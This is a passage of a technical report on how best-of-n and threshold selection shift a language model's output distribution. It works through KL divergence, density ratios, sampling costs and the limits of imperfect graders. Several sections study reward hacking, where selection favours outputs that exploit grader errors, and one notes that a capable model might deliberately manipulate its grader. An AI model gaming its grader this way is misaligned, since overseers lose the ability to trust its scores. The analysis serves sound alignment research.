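*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining distance to the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most sinh²(β/2)/n nats. With a million draws, this bound is 0.0055 nats at β = 10, but at β = 20 it is 121 nats, which is too large to guarantee anything. Strong preferences need many draws because an output can be picked only if it appears in the batch. As in the hitting problem, finding the single best output reliably requires n to exceed one over its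 base probability.

With a perfect ranker, soft best-of-n gives up some quality for that control. Aminian and colleagues conclude that ordinary best-of-n is better when the score is accurate, and that the soft version can do better when the score is flawed.

### One selection measured in several ways

KL divergence is only one way to compare two distributions, and the others can make the same selection look very different. Three of them matter here:

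- The largest density ratio is the greatest factor by which selection raises any output's probability.
- The chi-squared divergence is the average of (density ratio − 1)², taken over the *base* distribution.
- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It can't exceed 1.

Conditioning on the top q gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1 from the base distribution and a total variation of 1 − q. For best-of-n, Mroueh derives a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) and also gives formulas for total variation and several other measures. Like the KL formula, these best-of-n formulas are exact when there are no ties and upper bounds otherwise. The values below were calculated for this report by applying the formulas to the one-in-a-million case and are not published figures.

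| Measure | Top millionth | Best of a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, nats | 13.82 | 12.82 |
| KL divergence, bits | 19.93 | 18.49 |
| Largest density ratio | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 999,999 | about 500,000 |
| Total variation | 0.999999 | 0.999985 |
| KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, nats | infinite | 999,985 |

KL divergence and chi-squared disagree mostly because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, while chi-squared averages the square of the ratio. When every accepted output has the same ratio, as in conditioning, each measure can be calculated from the other.

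KL divergence is also small compared with the roughly 3,000 bits of free choice in a page of text. Selecting a one-in-a-million page takes twenty bits, less than 1% of that, so the page can look much like an ordinary one in most respects.

Total variation, at the opposite extreme, is almost 1 here because nearly everything the selected distribution produces comes from a region that the base distribution almost never reaches. But it is already 0.999 for one in a thousand, so it hardly distinguishes 10 bits from 20. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. That bound is 2.63 here, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 at 2 nats, which corresponds to keeping the top 13.5%, and stricter selection only raises it further.

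The swapped KL divergence averages over ordinary drafts instead of selected ones. It is infinite for conditioning, which gives most ordinary drafts zero probability. Best-of-a-million gives them extremely small but nonzero probabilities, so its divergence is finite.

KL divergence can still be used to estimate how far selection can raise the average score. Mroueh proves that if scores have tails no fatter than a normal distribution's, the increase is at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. For the top millionth on a normally distributed trait, the limit is 5.26 standard deviations and the actual average is 4.95. For the best of a million samples on the same trait, the limit is 5.06 and the actual average is about 4.86. Doubling the KL divergence raises the limit by only 41%. Fatter tails, like those of the Pareto distribution, can allow larger gains.

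But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small density ratio. Suppose a system returns an ordinary draft 90% of the time and a draft from the top millionth the other 10%. Its KL divergence is only 1.06 nats, or 1.5 bits. Keeping only the top 35% of drafts would give about the same divergence, but would make no draft more than about three times likelier. The mixed system makes every draft in the top millionth 100,000 times likelier. Its KL divergence stays small because it returns such drafts only a tenth of the time, and the logarithm shrinks their ratio.

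Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as a sign that a model has kept most of its abilities. KL divergence is an average of the log density ratio, which seems appropriate for that purpose. It is the wrong measure for rare disasters, because the quantilizer's bound on harm follows from the largest density ratio, which is a million for both kinds of selection.

### What a million draws costs

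In 2022, DeepMind drew as many as a million samples per problem with AlphaCode, its system for programming contests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, ran each candidate program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. They grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. On their validation problems, the largest system solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million.

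Taking a thousand times as many samples raised the share of solved problems by 13 percentage points. Li and colleagues write that the costs "quickly become prohibitive", even though the programs were short and the models small by current standards. A model with 1.15 billion parameters produced 4.74 samples per second on one of Google's AI chips, so a million samples took about 59 chip-hours per problem. Li and colleagues also found that better models gain more from each additional sample and can reach a given success rate with exponentially fewer samples.

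Later systems mostly went in that direction. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, report that AlphaCode 2 still used up to a million samples per problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two systems for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. The first, o1-ioi, drew 10,000 solutions per subtask and chose among them with an elaborate procedure people designed for the contest. Its successor, o3, did better with 1,024 samples per problem and a simple selection rule.

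Samadi and colleagues reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad with GenCluster, which draws 5,000 solutions per subtask from a model that anyone can download. Going from 50 draws to 5,000 raised the score from 332 to 447 out of 600. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used up to 1,000 solutions per problem at the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university contest, and solved 10 of the 12 problems.

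| System | Draws per problem or subtask | KL divergence if only the best is kept, bits | Chance of a one-in-a-million draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, largest run | 1,000,000 | 18.49 | 63.2% |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 11.85 | 1.0% |
| GenCluster | 5,000 | 10.85 | 0.5% |
| o3 | 1,024 | 8.56 | 0.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, ICPC | 1,000 | 8.52 | 0.1% |

The last two columns apply the formulas above to the published sample counts. They overstate the selection somewhat, because contests allow several submissions per problem, so no system had to choose a single program. Even so, the figures for the recent systems are about 10 bits below one in a million. o3 gained through training some of what AlphaCode gained through sampling. Training changes the base distribution, so the sample count doesn't include its effect.

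More sampling still helps when a program can recognize a correct answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the share of problems with at least one correct sample kept growing as the number of samples increased by four orders of magnitude. One model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) likewise finds no limit to the benefit of more samples on a single problem, as long as a verifier picks out the correct one.

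The benefit seems to be shrinking with newer models, though. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared one attempt with ten on five benchmarks, and later models tended to gain less from the extra attempts on all five. This is weak evidence about rare breakthroughs, because ten attempts is far fewer than a million and a model that already solves most of a benchmark has little left to gain.

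Searches with millions of candidates can be cheap when each candidate is short. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies small programs, generated two million programs for one mathematical result at a cost of $800 to $1,400, or less than a tenth of a cent per program. But each FunSearch program builds on earlier ones, so the programs aren't independent draws from a fixed base distribution and the formulas above don't apply. Methods that learn from earlier attempts can also need far fewer samples. *The Little Scientist* made 2,100 calls to a language model for a top-ranked result on a different problem, and it cites another system, ShinkaEvolve, that needed as few as 150 samples on some tasks.

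Research-level attempts are much more expensive. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and four other recent models one attempt each at 68 open mathematical conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. At that limit, a million attempts at one conjecture would cost $300 million and take about 8,200 years of working time in total, although they could run in parallel. A 95% chance of getting a one-in-a-million attempt would require three million attempts, at $900 million. Some attempts would finish early and prices may fall, but for now sampling on this scale is practical only for short outputs or for a few questions that somebody considers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

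Somebody also has to rank the results. A person who spent one minute on each of a million drafts would need about eight years of full-time work, and one minute is not enough to judge a research paper. In practice, an automatic grader would have to do nearly all of the ranking.

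## What an imperfect selector does to the 20 bits

An automatic grader will rank some drafts in the wrong order, so the top millionth by score will differ from the top millionth by quality. Keeping the top millionth by score still takes 19.93 bits and still multiplies the probability of each accepted draft by a million, but the grader's errors reduce the resulting gain in quality.

### Bits of score and bits of quality

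Suppose score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. A draft that scores s standard deviations above the mean then has an expected quality ρ × s standard deviations above the mean. The top millionth of drafts by score average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean score, so at a correlation of 0.5 their expected quality is 2.47 standard deviations above the mean. About one ordinary draft in 150 is at least that good, which corresponds to 7.2 bits of selection on quality.

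The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. These are properties of the normal distribution and not published measurements.

| Correlation | Random pairs ranked correctly | Average quality, standard deviations | Rarity of that quality | Bits | Selected drafts truly in the top millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 1.48 | 1 in 15 | 3.9 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.47 | 1 in 150 | 7.2 | 0.4% |
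| 0.7 | 75% | 3.46 | 1 in 3,800 | 11.9 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 4.45 | 1 in 237,000 | 17.9 | 26% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 4.95 | 1 in 2.7 million | 21.3 | 100% |

(The last row exceeds 19.93 bits because the average member of the top millionth lies above its threshold.)

A developer can estimate the second column by showing the grader random pairs of drafts whose order is already known. A grader that gets two pairs in three right is useful for choosing between two drafts, but it turns 20 bits of selection into only about 7 bits of quality. The bits of quality are roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, because rarity in a normal distribution depends on the square of the distance from the mean.

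A perfect ranker could reach the same average quality of 2.47 by keeping the best 1.7% of drafts, which would multiply hidden harm by at most 58. For the grader with a correlation of 0.5, reaching that average quality raises this limit to a million.

Selecting harder is a poor remedy. At a correlation of 0.5, expected quality reaches the one-in-a-million threshold only at a score 9.5 standard deviations above the mean. About one draft in 10²¹ scores that high, so the developer would need 70 bits of selection. At a correlation of 0.9, 24 bits are enough.

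Writing the score as quality plus independent noise shows where the missing bits go. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when both are normal, the gain in score divides between them in proportion to their variances. If the score's correlation with quality is 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of quality. The average selected draft then scores 9.90 standard deviations of quality above the mean, with 2.47 coming from quality and 7.42 from noise. This kind of error is mild because more selection still raises average quality, though inefficiently.

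### Filters with false positives

Some selectors only pass or fail a draft. Suppose a test passes every draft in the top millionth by quality and one in 10,000 of the others, the same error rates as the careful referee's letters. Again, only about 1% of the passes are genuine. The test accepts one draft in 9,900, which is 13.3 bits of selection. This is 6.7 bits short of 20, which is why the other 99% of passes are false.

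For a share p of the passes to be genuine, the false-positive rate must be about

q × (1 − p)/p.

When q is one in a million, the false-positive rate can be at most one in a million for half the passes to be genuine, one in 9 million for 90%, and one in 99 million for 99%. If the test also misses half of the true cases, each of these rates must be half as large.

Rates this low are hard to verify. As with a failed search, 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million failures, so the test would have to reject about three million known bad drafts in a row. For a rate of one in 99 million, it would have to reject about 300 million. Identifying those drafts as bad also requires a better test than the one being checked.

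A search that succeeds much sooner than expected is an easy-to-notice sign that the test may be unreliable. If genuine cases turn up once in a million draws and the test passes something within the first ten thousand, the pass is probably false, unless there are other reasons to think that good drafts are more common than one in a million.

A second test helps as much as a second referee's letter if the two tests fail independently. But suppose one ordinary draft in 100,000 contains something that fools every grader trained on similar data. Ten such drafts in a million will pass however many of these graders the developer adds. Since only one draft in a million is genuine, the genuine share of the drafts that pass can't rise above one in eleven.

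### Luck in a researcher's record

Ranking people by what they have achieved also uses a proxy, because achievement depends partly on luck. *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) found that a scientist's most-cited paper was about equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. In the paper's model, a publication's impact is the product of a factor specific to the scientist, which stays the same throughout their career, and a factor that varies at random from paper to paper.

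The random timing fits this model but doesn't by itself show how large the luck is. As an invented example, suppose that luck has four times the variance of ability in the logarithm of a paper's impact, and that both are normal. A single paper's impact then has a correlation of 0.45 with its author's ability, so the author of a one-in-a-million paper is on average about a one-in-74 researcher. Ranking people by their average over twenty papers raises the correlation to 0.91, and the top millionth then have an average ability of about one in 320,000.

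Averaging helps this much only if each paper's luck is independent of the last one's, and it may not be. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that the timing of a scientist's best paper looked random, but the next-best papers tended to come close to it in time. If such streaks are luck, twenty papers contain fewer than twenty independent pieces of evidence. If they reflect a temporary rise in ability, the developer wants to select the researcher during those years rather than the researcher in general.

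Whether luck counts as an error also depends on what the developer wants. If they want a particular brilliant paper, luck is not an error, because the paper is just as good if its author stumbled on the idea. Luck is an error if they prompt a model with a celebrated author's name to sample new papers, because they should expect those papers to reflect the author's ability but not the luck. Citations a paper gets because it is fashionable are an error in both cases.

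### When large errors are more common than great quality

So far the noise has been normal, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when they are more common. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. In symbols, for error X,

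e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

A Pareto distribution meets this definition, while a normal distribution doesn't.

Their result for conditioning concerns a selector that accepts every output above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. As the threshold rises, the expected quality of the accepted outputs returns to the average of the base distribution. In other words, extreme selection does no better than none. The theorem requires that:

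- quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite mean;
- error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, which implies that a very large sum of two errors almost always comes from one huge error;
- the probability of quality above x, relative to that of error above x, shrinks faster than 1/x.

An example shows how soon this can matter. Let quality be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the grader add an error from a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and a minimum of 0.1. The average error is 0.2, and only one draft in 100 has an error above 1. The average quality of the accepted drafts, calculated numerically, is:

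| Accepted fraction | Bits | Perfect ranker | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.32 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.64 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.97 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.29 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.93 | 4.9 | 0.02 |

In this example, one draft in 2,500 has an error above 5, while only one in 3.5 million has quality above 5, so almost every draft at the top of the ranking is an ordinary one with a huge error. But a developer who tested this grader by keeping the top-ranked tenth of drafts would find it nearly perfect.

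With light-tailed error, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that expected quality grows without bound as the threshold rises, if the error is independent of quality, its tail falls faster than every exponential, and quality has no upper limit. Replacing the Pareto error with a normal one of standard deviation 0.2 gives an average quality of 4.85 in the top millionth, almost as high as a perfect ranker gives.

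The outcome depends on whether quality or error has the heavier tail, which may be good news for research. If breakthroughs follow a Pareto distribution, the theorem's third condition can fail. A very large score then comes from either huge quality or huge error, in proportion to how common each is at that size. If quality and error have the same exponent but huge errors are a tenth as common as huge quality, about ten in eleven of the top-scoring drafts are genuine breakthroughs. A developer looking for breakthroughs therefore needs a grader whose large mistakes are rarer than breakthroughs, which is demanding but not unreasonable.

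#### Why a small KL divergence doesn't help

Kwa and colleagues also prove that with heavy-tailed scores, the average score can rise by any amount while the KL divergence from the base distribution stays arbitrarily close to zero. A model can do this by very occasionally returning a draft with an enormous error. In the example above, one draft in a million has an error above 100, and those errors average 200. A model that returns such a draft once in 1,000 outputs raises its average score by 0.2, at a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. Errors above 100,000 occur once in 10¹² drafts and average 200,000. Returning a draft with such an error once in 20,000 outputs raises the average score by 10 at a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats, while average quality hardly changes.

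With light-tailed scores, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the average score. The heavy-tailed result shows only that certain models exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely grow together. They think trouble is more likely when developers fix the divergence at a target value, because a model can then raise its score further by making its rare errors more severe.

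#### Do real graders have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are models trained to predict the outputs people prefer. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked approximately normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked light-tailed for one reward model and were ambiguous for the other. The researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A model that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, nearly that of one-in-a-million selection, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

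This is mildly reassuring, but a sample of 16,000 reaches only 14 bits into the tail. It would probably miss a flaw that affects one response in 100,000, and at 20 bits, responses with that flaw could make up the entire accepted set.

Light-tailed errors are also not enough if they aren't independent of quality. One of their counterexamples is a grader that judges very good and very bad work exactly but adds normal noise, with a standard deviation of 2, to anything within one standard deviation of average quality. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go to mediocre drafts with large positive errors, and expected quality returns to average as the threshold rises. A grader that can reliably judge routine mistakes and famous results, but not the work in between, might behave somewhat like this.

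### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and called them gold scores. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. Then they selected the responses that the smaller models scored highest and measured the gold scores of those responses.

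As n grew, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √KL,

and α and β depend on the grader. They chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 draws and then tested it on up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it predicted the results well. Larger graders and graders with more training data held up better.

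On this curve, the gain returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Best-of-a-million has a KL divergence of 12.82 nats, so it would beat an unselected draft only if the peak came later than 3.2 nats, or about 66 draws. The last of the million draws would increase the gain only if the peak came after a million draws. This extrapolates beyond the paper's data, and the paper warns that the curve may break down once a model is capable enough to manipulate its grader deliberately.

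Independent normal noise can't produce a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches outputs unlike those the grader was trained on. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that whatever earns an undeserved score often also makes the response worse.

#### Does quality turn only once?

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) reproduced the rise and fall with 12,600 responses per prompt. They also offered a theorem that, as n grows, expected quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If that is right, a developer who has a sample with known quality can find the peak and stop there, and the paper gives an algorithm for this.

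The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too strong. Suppose quality is 0 below the 20th percentile of the proxy ranking, 1 from the 20th to the 80th, 0.5 from the 80th to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. Expected quality under best-of-n rises from 0.70 at one draw to 0.78 at two, falls to 0.51 at 25, and then climbs towards 1. The theorem does hold if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, but a developer has to check that, and can learn nothing about the top millionth from a few thousand responses.

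Khalaf and colleagues also built a synthetic grader that was exactly right except near the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when the fault affected only the top 5% of responses, a softer selection rule beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached about 50. One would expect trouble at that point because the winner of 50 draws comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

#### The same selection with different graders

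Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, kept the best of 8,192 responses from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, with four different reward models. The tests were GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and MATH, a set of harder problems. The selection is about 11.6 bits in every case, but the change in accuracy relative to the unselected model differs widely:

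| Grader | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| GEMMA-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| LLAMA-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the weakest grader, choosing from thousands of responses did worse on GSM8K than taking the first one. (Its loss on MMLU is barely larger than the margin of error.)

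Their theory explains why the danger grows with n. Let ε be the grader's typical error on ordinary responses, measured as the square root of the average squared error. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times likelier, so it multiplies the average squared error by at most n and the typical error by at most √n. Up to constants, the possible loss from a faulty grader is therefore

√n × ε.

At a million draws, √n is 1,000. If quality runs from 0 to 1, the guarantee is worthless unless the typical error is below 0.001. An error of 0.01, which most people would consider excellent, makes the guarantee worthless at about 10,000 draws.

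This worst case isn't contrived. A grader that is exactly right on all but one in a million drafts, and gives that one full marks instead of zero, has a typical error of 0.001. A million draws will include at least one such draft 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that for some graders the loss grows in proportion to √n, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Remedies, and what they cost a search for rare work

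A developer can limit the damage by capping the selection pressure, even as the number of draws increases. Huang and colleagues propose a method that accepts each response with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. This limits the density ratio, however many draws the developer makes. On GSM8K with the weakest grader, the method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. With the two best graders, it did slightly worse than ordinary best-of-n. This fits what Aminian and colleagues concluded about soft best-of-n.

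Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliar responses instead. They train a small network to predict the grader's internal representation of typical responses. If its prediction for a new response is poor, the response is probably unlike those the grader can judge, and they subtract a penalty from its score. Using Llama-3.2-3B and the OASST grader, they compared the best accuracy at any number of draws with the accuracy at 512:

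| Test | Grader alone: peak | Grader alone: 512 draws | With penalty: peak | With penalty: 512 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, ignoring the grader and choosing the most typical response did best, scoring 22.1% at 512 draws. This works for test questions because their correct answers tend to look ordinary. A one-in-a-million research paper is by definition unusual, so penalizing unfamiliar work would probably remove much of what the developer is looking for.

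Better training data is the other obvious remedy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, quality is normal with standard deviation σ, and a developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. A fraction p of all responses is relevant to the current prompt. The expected gain in quality can't exceed

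σ × √(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Selection beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats is wasted, because the comparisons contain no information to guide it. For the data to support the 13.82 nats of one in a million, pM must be at least 500,000, and even that may not be enough. The method proven to work compares every pair in a fixed set of responses, which takes about half a trillion comparisons for a million relevant responses. The paper's model doesn't allow pairs to be chosen based on earlier results, as they are in a knockout tournament. With a judge that never errs, such a tournament would find the best of a million drafts in 999,999 comparisons.

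They tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 draws. The peak gain in quality closely followed the square root of ln M, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest graders. If the square-root relationship is right, a thousand times as much data would raise the theoretical ceiling by only about a quarter.

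### How near the experiments come to 20 bits

None of these experiments with learned graders reaches a million draws. The third column applies the best-of-n formula to the published sample counts.

| Experiment | Most responses per prompt | KL divergence of keeping the best, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 60,000 | 14.4 |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 12,600 | 12.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | 8,192 | 11.6 |
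| Aouad and colleagues | 8,192 | 11.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | 512 | 7.6 |
| One in a million, for comparison | 1,000,000 | 18.5 |

The longest run is 4 bits short of 20, so a million draws would allow a density ratio about 17 times larger than any in the table. The graders were also small by current standards, and most of the tasks were chat prompts or school problems. A much better grader could move the peak further out, but nobody seems to have shown that such a grader stays reliable at 20 bits. It would be surprising if it did on difficult research, where even experts disagree about quality.

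An exact verifier has no false positives, so every draft that passes is genuine, the √n term vanishes, and more draws can only help. Code comes close to this case because a developer can run it. AlphaCode's example tests were incomplete, though, so a program could pass them and still be wrong.

Mathematics comes even closer. If the developer writes a precise statement and asks for a formal proof, a proof checker can test a million attempts, and how persuasive they sound has no effect on the result. All the selection then goes into finding a valid proof. But the checker doesn't assess whether the statement was worth proving, and much of what distinguishes a one-in-a-million researcher is the choice of what to work on. If the statements also come from the model, somebody has to rank them by importance, which again requires a proxy score.

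## Selecting a person once, or selecting every output and every step

Every figure so far describes a single round of selection, but a developer can choose the researcher, then the best of that researcher's drafts, and then the best option at each step of the work. Any of these could be described as asking for one-in-a-million research, but the totals range from under 20 bits to about 200. These totals follow from the definitions of bits and KL divergence and don't come from a published source.

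### Choosing the researcher and taking a typical paper

Suppose the developer picks a random member of the top millionth of researchers and takes a typical piece of that person's work, without ranking the work itself. Let S be the event that a random researcher belongs to the top millionth, so that P(S) = q. For any text x,

P(x | S) = P(x and S) / P(S) ≤ P(x) / q,

because x and S can't occur together more often than x occurs at all. No text becomes more than a million times likelier. The length of x doesn't matter, so the limit is the same for an abstract as for a lifetime's collected papers.

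KL divergence has a matching limit, which follows from the data-processing inequality. If two distributions go through the same process, random or not, the KL divergence between them can't increase. Writing is the same process for both groups here, because each person writes the same way whether or not anybody selected them. The selected researchers are 19.93 bits from ordinary researchers, so their texts are at most 19.93 bits from ordinary researchers' texts.

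The divergence is often smaller, because one text is only partial evidence of who wrote it. Suppose, for example, that the top millionth of researchers always write outstanding papers, that everyone else does so one time in 1,000, and that outstanding papers look alike whoever wrote them. One paper by a selected researcher is then 9.96 bits from the base distribution, since ordinary researchers write nearly all the outstanding papers. Two papers by the same person come to 18.93 bits, because half the researchers who write two outstanding papers in a row are ordinary. Three papers come to 19.93 bits, and further papers can't raise the total above that.

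The nearest equivalent with a language model is to write a prompt that identifies an author by their record, then draw a single sample. Nobody ranks the new paper, so it can't be chosen for exploiting a grader's flaws. Selecting the author may still favour people who habitually write to impress graders, but it can make their papers at most a million times more likely.

### Ranking that researcher's drafts as well

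If the developer also keeps only the top millionth of the selected researcher's drafts, the bits add up to 39.86 and the density ratio can reach a trillion. Taking the best of a million drafts instead gives a total of 38.42 bits. Jermyn described a similar situation, in which the same biologist has the best insight of a lifetime, but this much selection among drafts would take much longer than a lifetime.

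The best of a researcher's 200 papers is one in 200, or 7.64 bits, so the best paper of a one-in-a-million researcher's career represents about 27.6 bits. A draft from the top millionth of that person's work would turn up about once in 5,000 such careers. If all 11.9 million living researchers wrote 200 papers each, there would be about a one in 420 chance that any of the 2.4 billion papers was one in a trillion. The request still sounds like a description of a person, but people have almost no experience of work this rare.

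Sampling in stages also produces these bits with far fewer draws. The developer needs about two million draws, a million to find the researcher and a million to find the draft. Finding a one-in-a-trillion paper by sampling directly from the base distribution would take about a trillion. Each stage multiplies the density ratio but only adds to the number of draws, so a modest number of samples can still produce strong selection.

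### Selecting at every step

Suppose a project has ten steps, such as choosing a question and designing an experiment, and the developer makes a top-millionth choice at each. The options at each step are sampled from the base distribution, given the work so far. Ten such choices add up to 199.3 bits, and a whole project can become 10⁶⁰ times likelier than under the base distribution, even though finding those choices takes only ten million draws on average.

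Mild selection adds up when it is repeated. Keeping the top tenth takes 3.32 bits, so doing it six times in a row takes 19.93 bits, the same as selecting one in a million.

| What the developer selects | Bits | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A top-millionth researcher, then a typical paper | at most 19.93 | 10⁶ |
| The top tenth at each of six steps | 19.93 | 10⁶ |
| A top-millionth researcher, then a top-millionth draft | 39.86 | 10¹² |
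| The top millionth at each of ten steps | 199.3 | 10⁶⁰ |
| The better half at each of 200 paragraphs | 200 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

A developer who wants to stay within 20 bits over ten steps can keep about the top quarter of candidates at each step. Even choosing the better of two versions of every paragraph, which looks like ordinary editing, exceeds 20 bits over a long enough paper.

### Twenty bits spread over a paper

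Selection can be finer still, since a language model makes a choice at every token. The chain rule for KL divergence says how these choices add up. For a selected distribution P and a base distribution B,

KL(P ‖ B) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(token t | text so far) ‖ B(token t | text so far) ) ],

where the average E runs over texts drawn from P. In words, the total for a text is the sum of the divergences at each token, given everything before it.

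Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use this structure to estimate the total. Nobody can compute it exactly, because it involves infinitely many possible strings. Their method samples texts from one model, calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, and adds these up. The simpler method of comparing the two models' probabilities for the sampled texts is also right on average, but it is noisier and can give a negative estimate, although the true value is never negative.

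Over a paper of 10,000 tokens, 19.93 bits is 0.0020 bits per token, or 0.0014 nats. Suppose every token is a choice between two equally likely options. The developer could use all 19.93 bits by raising the probability of one option from 50% to 52.6% at every token, or by forcing about 20 of the choices and leaving the rest unchanged.

Both methods have a KL divergence of about 20 bits, but they carry different risks. Forcing 20 choices makes no paper more than about a million times more likely, while nudging every choice makes a paper in which all 10,000 go the favoured way about 10²²² times more likely. Such a paper will never turn up, but a small divergence at each token clearly doesn't limit the density ratio of a whole text to a million.

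### How far training already moves a model

These totals are easier to judge when compared with the changes developers already make to turn a base model, which only predicts text, into a finished product. Two common methods are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), which has it produce its own answers and rewards the good ones.

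Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with each method. They then measured the KL divergence of its token distributions from the base model on mathematics (MATH-500) and instruction-following (IFEval) tasks. The last two columns are calculated by treating their figures as average nats per token and assuming that the average stays the same over a long text.

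| Training method | Test | Reported KL divergence | Total over 10,000 tokens, bits | Tokens needed to reach 19.93 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | MATH-500 | 0.084 | 1,200 | 164 |
| RL | IFEval | 0.019 | 270 | 727 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | MATH-500 | 0.372 | 5,400 | 37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | 0.283 | 4,100 | 49 |

This is why totals per text can't be compared directly with averages per token. Over 10,000 tokens, RL at 0.084 nats per token moves the model about 60 times more than one-in-a-million selection, which is 13.82 nats in total. Comparing 0.084 directly with 13.82 would suggest that RL moves it 160 times less. The unit also matters in *Closing the Loop* (2026), where the divergence from the starting model grew from 0.013 to 0.084 during a successful run on school mathematics. For a 200-token answer, 0.084 nats would be 24 bits in total if measured per token, but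 only 0.12 bits if measured over the entire answer.

The extrapolation to 10,000 tokens is probably too high for RL, because the changes aren't spread evenly. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that the divergence between base and RL-trained models peaked at the first two tokens of a response and stayed small afterwards. In Olmo-3-7B, RL raised the probability of one opening ending in "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65, which alone accounts for at least one bit. In Qwen3-14B, the probability of an opening with "Alright" rose from 0.04 to 0.58, which accounts for at least 1.7 bits.

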